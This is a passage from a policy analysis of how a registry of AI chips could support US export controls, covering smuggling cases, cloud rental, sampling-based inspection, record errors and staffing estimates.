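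Tang and Tran call remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a November 2026 letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reporting that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Under a new Commerce Department rule, also described in the article, suppliers need a license if they know that a data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in, or ultimately owned from, countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

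Enforcing such a rule requires a record of customers, which an ownership registry does not contain. Rented chips are easier to control than sold ones in that cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off at once. But it is hard to know who the customer is, since a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary.

A customer can also split a large job among several providers. Tang and Tran describe a working group whose members suggested that if a job could run on about ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be ten times lower. Many more ordinary customers would then have to identify themselves and accept closer monitoring.

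Smuggling chips and renting them through the cloud are partly substitutes. If a registry made smuggling harder, some buyers would rent instead. Tang and Tran expect that stricter cloud rules could push others back toward smuggling. The government would need to watch both routes to know whether a registry had reduced Chinese access to computing power or only shifted it from smuggled chips to rented ones.

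### False statements and records to compare

A registry could still be useful against people who lie to it, because a false entry is evidence. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment alleges that Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the December inspection, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracies to defraud the United States, obstruct justice and break export controls. With regular signed inventories, prosecutors could compare a company's claim to hold 2,000 servers with what was in its warehouse, without first having to trace the servers to China. They would still have to show that whoever signed knew the claim was false.

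American law already punished the alleged lies in these cases, and the threat of punishment did not deter the people accused of telling them. A registry would mainly require smugglers to lie more often and involve more people in the lies. The threat also works best on people within reach of American courts. Authorities arrested Liaw, Sun and the four defendants in the Janford case in the United States, but the director of a foreign shell company may never enter the country. A registry could help by requiring the seller to confirm the buyer's statement, since a large server maker has much more to lose than a shell company.

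A registry would also give investigators records to compare with outside evidence. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of an Nvidia GB300 rack in loan documents from Shanghai, where a company had offered the rack as collateral. Exporting such a rack to China without a license is illegal. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the rack. Gigabyte would not say who had bought it. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia hardware to the site.

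With a central record, an investigator could have looked up the buyer in minutes and asked where the rack was supposed to be. Even a buyer that had resold it honestly would have had to name the next owner, much as a COMSEC custodian has to produce a receipt. Rehman argues that the Chip Security Act should make such a record compulsory, both for enforcement now and for verifying a treaty later.

Customs records could provide more leads. In May 2025, one of the companies at the Shanghai site received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia declared as "storage chassis". The product code was for computing servers, and each unit cost about $264,000, far too much for a storage chassis but plausible for a server with restricted chips. An investigator could have searched a registry for about 40 servers in Malaysia that had recently stopped reporting. The company's loan documents also listed 32 servers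 with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, so an investigator could not have identified the servers' first buyer from those documents, even with a complete registry.

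## Whether item-by-item accounting scales to millions of chips

Investigators can search a registry for 40 missing servers only if it lists nearly every server and most of its entries are right. NSA and the military services keep such records for far fewer items than there are AI chips in the world. Small samples and electronic checks can replace most of the counting, so the larger number is easier to deal with than mistakes in the records, chips sold before the registry starts, and owners with only a few chips.

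### The two populations

Public figures for CCIs are scarce. The Navy had about 440,000 items of COMSEC equipment in 2010, a count that probably included some classified machines as well as CCIs. The DoD Office of Inspector General asked for inventory data in its 2024 evaluation but left the totals out of its public summary. If each of the department's seven central offices of record had as many items as the Navy, the total would be about 3 million. That is only a guess, since four of the offices belong to intelligence agencies, which probably have far fewer items than the Navy, and the Army may have more.

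The information about AI chips is better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates deliveries of each chip model by quarter. The table combines its January 2026 data with later figures from its *Methodology*, which explains the estimates.

| Chips | Period | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, outside China | To October 2025 | 7.0 million |
| Nvidia A100 | 2022–2023 | 0.9 million |
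| Nvidia models for China (A800, H800, H20) | 2022–2024 | 1.2 million |
| Google TPUs | Late 2022 to 2024 | 3.3 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | To early 2026 | 1.4 million |
| Older Amazon chips | 2024 | 0.2–1.0 million |
| Huawei Ascend | 2024–2025 | 1.25 million |
| AMD Instinct | January to September 2024 | 0.3 million |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 2024–2025 | 0.1 million |
| **Total** | | **About 16 million** |

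The total leaves out Google's chips from 2025, AMD's since October 2024 and almost everything delivered in 2026, so the number delivered by now must be considerably higher. The total also includes some chips that their owners have since retired. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips, then lowered the figure when Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Its model of Nvidia's revenue gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, whereas Nvidia's own figure is 3 million. That 460,000-chip gap is far larger than any smuggling scheme prosecutors have described. Sales figures can therefore give a rough total, but they are too imprecise to reveal a few thousand missing chips.

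Chipmakers know exactly how many units they produce and sell. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, reported that it produced 127,673 units of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. A registry that received serial numbers from the factory would not need to estimate how many chips were made.

The table below compares the COMSEC equipment with the chips.

| | COMSEC equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 440,000 Navy items in 2010; perhaps a few million across the government | About 16 million delivered by the end of 2025, on an incomplete count |
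| Yearly additions | Unclear | 7 to 8 million in 2024 |
| Holders | Approved accounts and property books under 22 central offices and the Army and Air Force property systems | Five companies with most of the computing power, and an unknown number of smaller owners |
| Transfers per item | Usually few, each with a receipt | Often several before installation |
| Service life | More than ten years for some models | About three to six years |
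| Price | $2,000 target for the STU-III | About $2,700 for a Google TPU v5e, $25,000 for an Nvidia Hopper and up to about $49,000 for a Blackwell |

The most striking difference is in yearly additions. In an average month of 2024, manufacturers delivered more AI chips than the Navy's entire 2010 inventory of COMSEC equipment. Nvidia and Google together delivered about 2.3 million chips in 2023 and 6 million in 2024, so a registry would also have to grow quickly. Entering new chips should be easy because manufacturers can send the serial numbers in bulk, but updating the records when chips move, break or disappear would take more work.

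### Where the numbers favor chips

Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Makers outside Epoch's data probably account for less than 10 percent of the world total. A registry could therefore cover most new chips through agreements with a handful of companies.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their share of chips may differ, because a new chip has more computing power than an old one. Each company would be an enormous account by COMSEC standards, but it could afford full-time custodians and already needs to know where its machines are.

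Google and Amazon designed about 5 million of the 16 million chips in the table, mainly for their own data centers. Each goes from the manufacturer to the company that will use it and normally stays there. This is beginning to change. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

Counting would also cost less relative to the price of a chip than to that of a telephone. The Navy's repair facilities spent roughly $2 to $3.40 per item on counting each year. The higher figure would be about 0.01 percent of the price of a $25,000 Hopper chip, compared with 0.17 percent for a $2,000 telephone.

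Short service lives mean that old chips soon become less important, but also that owners must report many more disposals. If 10 million chips lasted five years on average and owners replaced them at a steady rate, 2 million would leave the registry every year. An auditor would have to check at least a sample of the disposal reports.

The remaining owners are the main difficulty. Epoch AI cannot fully identify them and groups a significant minority of the world's computing power under "Other". It does not map where each company keeps its chips, and its estimates for China exclude smuggled ones. A registry for export controls would need this missing information.

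Even when a data center is known, it may be hard to identify who owns its chips. A developer, outside investors and an AI company may own them jointly, while another company runs the building. A COMSEC account avoids this problem because it tracks custody rather than legal title. A chip registry could likewise hold the chips' operator accountable for them and record the owner separately.

Many chips are also between owners or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold chips with the computing power of 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million H100-equivalents were operating. The gap comes from an assumed three-month delay between sale and operation, not from a measurement. If it is about right, a fifth of the computing power sold was in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished data centers, where a location check would get no reply.

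### Counting every chip or taking a sample

The calculations below assume a registry of 10 million chips. This is fewer than the total delivered, but at least 2.6 million of the delivered chips were Chinese chips or Nvidia models for the Chinese market, and an American registry could not count on their owners to cooperate.

Scanning all the chips in a 100,000-chip data center at one minute each would take about 1,670 hours, or nearly a year's work for one person. That rate is based on the Navy's San Diego facility, which needed roughly a minute per item. Chips may take longer if technicians have to open machines, or less time if they can scan many labels on one rack.

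A random sample takes much less time. An inspector draws serial numbers at random from the registry's list and asks to see those chips. The chance of finding at least one chip missing is

probability of detection = 1 − C(*N* − *M*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here *N* is the number of chips the registry lists at the site, *M* is the number missing, and *n* is the number the inspector checks. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no missing chips, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the inspector finds at least one missing chip.

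| Missing from a site with 100,000 chips | Sample for a 95 percent chance of detection | Time at one minute per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 | 5 hours |
| 100 | About 2,950 | 49 hours |
| 10 | About 25,900 | 430 hours |
| 1 | 95,000 | 1,580 hours |

The required sample size depends mostly on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. To detect a 1 percent loss, an inspector needs to check about 300 chips whether the site has 100,000 or a million. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in late December 2025. At one minute per chip, a full scan would take 11,900 hours, but checking a sample large enough to detect a 1 percent loss would take about five hours.

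At that site, however, 1 percent is more than 7,000 chips. Detecting a loss of 100 chips would require a sample of about 21,000. Sampling works well for detecting large diversions, but it could not replace a complete count of encryption devices, because the loss of a single device may matter and sampling is a poor way to prove that nothing is missing.

A registry concerned with training runs that use as much computation as GPT-4's original training would want to notice a loss of about 1,000 chips, but could usually ignore a loss of ten. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates a developer who spreads chips over many small sites and connects them through ordinary internet links. In the simulation, 1,616 Nvidia GH200s could perform that much computation within two years, though the resulting model would be much worse than GPT-4 because this method uses computing power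 inefficiently.

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses the chips and that the owner cannot prepare for the choice. If the owner sees the sample a week in advance, it can borrow or relabel those machines. The sample also comes from the registry, so it cannot include chips the owner did not declare. To find those, an inspector would have to pick machines at random from the floor and check whether the registry lists them.

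### Mistakes in the records

If an inspector cannot find a chip, either someone has diverted it or someone has made a mistake. For example, a technician may have moved it to another hall without recording it, or a clerk may have entered the wrong number.

If 0.5 percent of the entries were wrong, a registry of 10 million chips would have 50,000 discrepancies to investigate. That rate is an assumption, and it may be optimistic. Staff at the American supercomputing center mentioned earlier replaced about 0.45 percent of the GPUs each year because of faults. If nobody recorded such replacements, a registry that began with perfect records would nearly reach the assumed error rate within a year.

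Errors also make a sample much harder to interpret. At an honest site with a 0.5 percent error rate, a sample of 300 chips would contain 1.5 discrepancies on average and have a 78 percent chance of containing at least one. Inspectors who treated every discrepancy as a diversion would accuse most honest owners. If 100 of 100,000 chips were missing, a sample of 2,950 would contain about three of them and about 15 ordinary errors.

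The inspector must follow up each discrepancy before drawing any conclusion. If the owner has a receipt or repair record showing that chip 4471 went back to the manufacturer in March, for example, the inspector can ask the manufacturer to confirm it. The longer owners take to produce such records, the longer a real diversion can go unnoticed among discrepancies caused by mistakes.

A registry can prevent some errors at little cost. It could add a check digit to every serial number, calculated from the other digits, so its software would reject most numbers with a mistyped digit or two swapped digits. It could also refuse a transfer until the buyer and seller had submitted matching lists of the chips. Neither measure would catch a technician who replaced a chip without reporting it.

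### Chips, boards, servers, racks and sites

The number of entries depends on the unit of account, and even the word "chip" is ambiguous. Nvidia's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI counts each package as one chip, so its figure is 3 million. If a law required companies to register "chips" without defining the term, two honest companies could report numbers that differ by a factor of two for the same hardware.

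The table shows how many entries a registry would need if all 10 million chips came in the same form. The site row assumes an average of 10,000 chips per site.

| Unit | Entries | What changes the record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10 million | Any replacement of a chip | A copied or false identity |
| Board with two chips | 5 million | Replacement of the board | A different chip on the same board |
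| Server with eight chips | 1.25 million | Replacement of the server | Missing or substituted chips inside |
| Rack with 72 chips | About 139,000 | Replacement or sale of the rack | Missing or substituted parts inside |
| Site | 1,000 | A change in the declared total | Any exchange that leaves the total the same |

Racks are an attractive unit to register because most Blackwell chips come in racks of 72. Suppose manufacturers sell 5 million chips in a year and each is transferred three times before installation. Recording each chip individually would create 15 million registry entries, but recording full racks would create only about 208,000. A rack also costs around $3 million, so asking an owner to sign for each one is reasonable.

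An inspector could quickly check whether racks are in place. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips in 1,389 racks, and the owner diverts about 1,000 chips by removing 14 whole racks. By the same formula, the inspector would have to look for about 270 racks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But if the owner took one chip from each of 1,000 racks, every rack would still be in place and the inspector would not detect the loss this way.

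Repairs gradually make a rack's record less accurate. If 0.45 percent of chips fail each year, about 73 percent of racks would contain at least one replacement after four years. The rack would keep its serial number, and no one could tell from the registry whether a technician had made an ordinary repair or someone had taken a working chip and left a dead one in its place.

Recording individual chips solves this problem but creates more work. At the same failure rate, owners of 10 million chips would have to report 45,000 replacements a year. If one chip on a two-chip board fails and a technician replaces the whole board, the working chip may go back to the manufacturer and later reappear in another machine. The registry would need one entry for its removal and another for its return to service.

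Sites are the easiest unit to check from outside. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a data center large enough for the most advanced training runs cannot be hidden because of the space and electricity it uses. But outside observation is too imprecise for accounting. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate 714,000 chips in New Carlisle, with a 90 percent range of 500,000 to 1 million. Hundreds of thousands of chips could be added or removed without the total leaving that range.

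A two-level record is probably the best choice. The registry would list each rack or server as the item a company signs for, along with the chips inside it. Companies would report transfers by rack and replacements by chip, and inspectors would sample chips within the racks they check.

If an owner split a rack, the registry would have to record the split. A company that sold 36 chips from a rack of 72 would report one sale, and the registry would create a new entry for the buyer. Without this step, the seller could keep the rack's entry while selling its chips a few at a time.

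### What electronic reading can and cannot prove

Electronic reading could remove most of the work of counting. The registry or an auditor would request a cryptographic attestation of identity from each chip, using a new random number each time so that an owner could not reuse an old reply. They could query thousands of chips at once over a network, so a check of 100,000 chips might take minutes instead of 1,670 hours.

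The check would also keep the records up to date. If a technician replaced a chip, the next reading would show a new identity in place of the old one. The registry could then request a single repair report instead of waiting for an inventory months later. This would prevent many of the 50,000 discrepancies from accumulating.

A valid reply does not prove where the chip is, which takes a separate location check. It also does not show who is using the chip or whether the owner has other, unregistered chips. The reply is worthless if someone has extracted the chip's secret key.

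A missing reply is even harder to interpret, because chips that are in boxes, under repair or switched off cannot respond. If 1 percent of 10 million chips were offline at any time, every check would find 100,000 chips that didn't reply, twice as many as the discrepancies from a 0.5 percent error rate. The registry would have to look for groups of chips that stopped replying together, or wait before acting, perhaps until a chip had not replied for a month, which would give a smuggler that month to move it.

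Older chips are a further problem because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can confirm a chip's identity in this way only on the company's two newest generations. Owners would have to count the older ones by hand or trust the numbers their own software reports. Google, Amazon, AMD and other makers would also need compatible systems, or the registry would have to accept several kinds of proof.

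Electronic reading could therefore replace most routine counts, while inspectors visited a sample of sites to look for older chips, undeclared chips and chips that don't respond. A dishonest owner would then have to get past both the electronic check and an inspector who might open any machine.

### The workload and ten officials

The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to require the equivalent of ten full-time employees. At 1,800 hours each, they would work 18,000 hours a year. The table compares this with the work of accounting for 10 million chips.

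| Task | Assumption | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every chip | Once a year, at one minute each | 167,000 | 93 |
| Resolve discrepancies | 50,000, at two hours each | 100,000 | 56 |
| Inspect samples | 1,000 sites, with two inspectors for a week at each | 80,000 | 44 |
| **Total** | | **347,000** | **193** |

The total of 193 people is about 19 times the budget office's figure. At the budget office's average of $240,000 per employee, they would cost about $46 million a year, or less than $5 per chip, which is still small compared with the price of the chips.

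The government would not have to do all this work. COMSEC custodians count their own equipment and correct most errors themselves, and the Army has only nine auditors to check its accounts. If chip owners did the scanning and cleared 95 percent of the discrepancies, officials would have to investigate the remaining 2,500. At a day each, that would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 people, in addition to the 44 needed for inspections.

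The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, which reduces the work further. If it applied to 2 million chips at 200 foreign sites, officials would have to handle about 500 difficult discrepancies and 200 inspections a year. That would take roughly 20,000 hours, again the work of about 11 people. The ten employees in the official estimate would already have other work, so on these assumptions the Commerce Department would need about twice that many to check the companies' accounting as well.

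The department could also rely on private auditors, as the act allows. It would then need fewer inspectors but would have to check the auditors, since the Supermicro indictment describes an attempt to find a friendly auditor.

These figures depend heavily on the error rate. If 3 percent of entries were wrong instead of 0.5 percent, 10 million chips would produce 300,000 discrepancies. After owners had cleared 95 percent of them, officials would still have 15,000 cases, which would take 67 people to handle. A registry should therefore spend money on accurate records before it spends more on counting.

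The budget office expects companies to have the information that Commerce could request "readily available". That is plausible for large data centers, which need inventories for repairs and accounting, but less certain for a reseller that bought a few servers and sold them within a month.

### Chips sold before the registry starts

A new registry would start with no record of who currently owned millions of existing chips. Manufacturers could supply the serial numbers and the first buyers, but those buyers are often server makers, so the registry would have to ask each company in the chain where the chips went next. If 10 percent of 10 million old chips had changed hands without a usable record, the registry could not trace one million of them to their present owners. That is 20 times the 50,000 discrepancies that a 0.5 percent error rate would produce.

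The registry could mark these chips as unconfirmed, since treating them all as missing would be a mistake. It could then work through the largest owners first, because five companies hold most of the computing power. It could confirm other chips when an owner asked for a warranty repair, applied for an export license or sold them.

The registry could also accept something like the Navy's possession reports, and give owners a year to file them without a penalty or questions about past record-keeping. After that, an inspector who found an undeclared chip would have better grounds for suspicion. An owner of smuggled chips might still not report them, so the registry would also need the manufacturers' lists.

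Chips that predate the registry would soon make up a small share of AI computing capacity. The world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued and the registry covered every new chip, unregistered chips would make up at most 30 percent of capacity after one year, 9 percent after two and 3 percent after three. Retiring older chips would lower these shares further.

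Old chips can still pose a risk even as their share falls. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that the A100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2020, is often the best choice for someone who wants to hide a training run, because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. In the simulation, 31,250 A100s at 625 small sites could within two years match the computation used to train Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. Those chips are about 3.5 percent of the A100s delivered since 2022. The hardware would cost about $441 million, and the resulting model would be worse than the original.

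Whether the old stock matters therefore depends on the registry's purpose. A registry that began with new chips would become useful within two or three years for finding the largest and newest clusters. But if the goal were to prevent anyone from secretly training a model like those of 2024, the registry would have gaps until the old chips wore out, which could take six years or more.

### Owners with only a few chips

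Small owners may take more work than large ones. If 1 percent of the 10 million chips were in groups of 16, each group with a different owner, the registry would have 6,250 extra accounts. The earlier estimate for a small STU-III account was 57 hours a year, or about 40 without key-related duties. At 40 hours each, these owners would spend 250,000 hours a year accounting for 100,000 chips, which is more time than it would take to scan all 10 million chips once.

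Exempting small clusters would shorten the registry, but a determined developer could avoid registration by dividing its chips into groups just below the limit. One proposed treaty would require owners to register only clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. In the simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, two groups of 16 H100s, costing about $1.6 million, were enough to exceed the treaty's limit on training. With 34 groups of 16 GH200s, at about $31 million, a developer could reach the level at which the European Union requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models. The paper recommends additional thresholds based on memory, so that a group of older chips with plenty of memory would not escape registration.

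A registry could instead record small owners' purchases and sales without requiring inventories or audits, in a lighter category somewhat like the one for CHVPs. The seller would report the serial numbers, and the owner would not have to do anything until it sold or scrapped the chips. If one company bought 16 chips for each of 34 addresses, the registry's operator could add up the purchases and find that the company owned 544 chips.

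This would fail if the developer used 34 unrelated companies as buyers. The registry could look for shared directors, payment accounts or delivery addresses, but it would need to know who really owned each company. Checking ownership is closer to the review before a COMSEC account opens than to anything a COMSEC custodian does with a serial number, and for small buyers it could cost more than tracking their chips.
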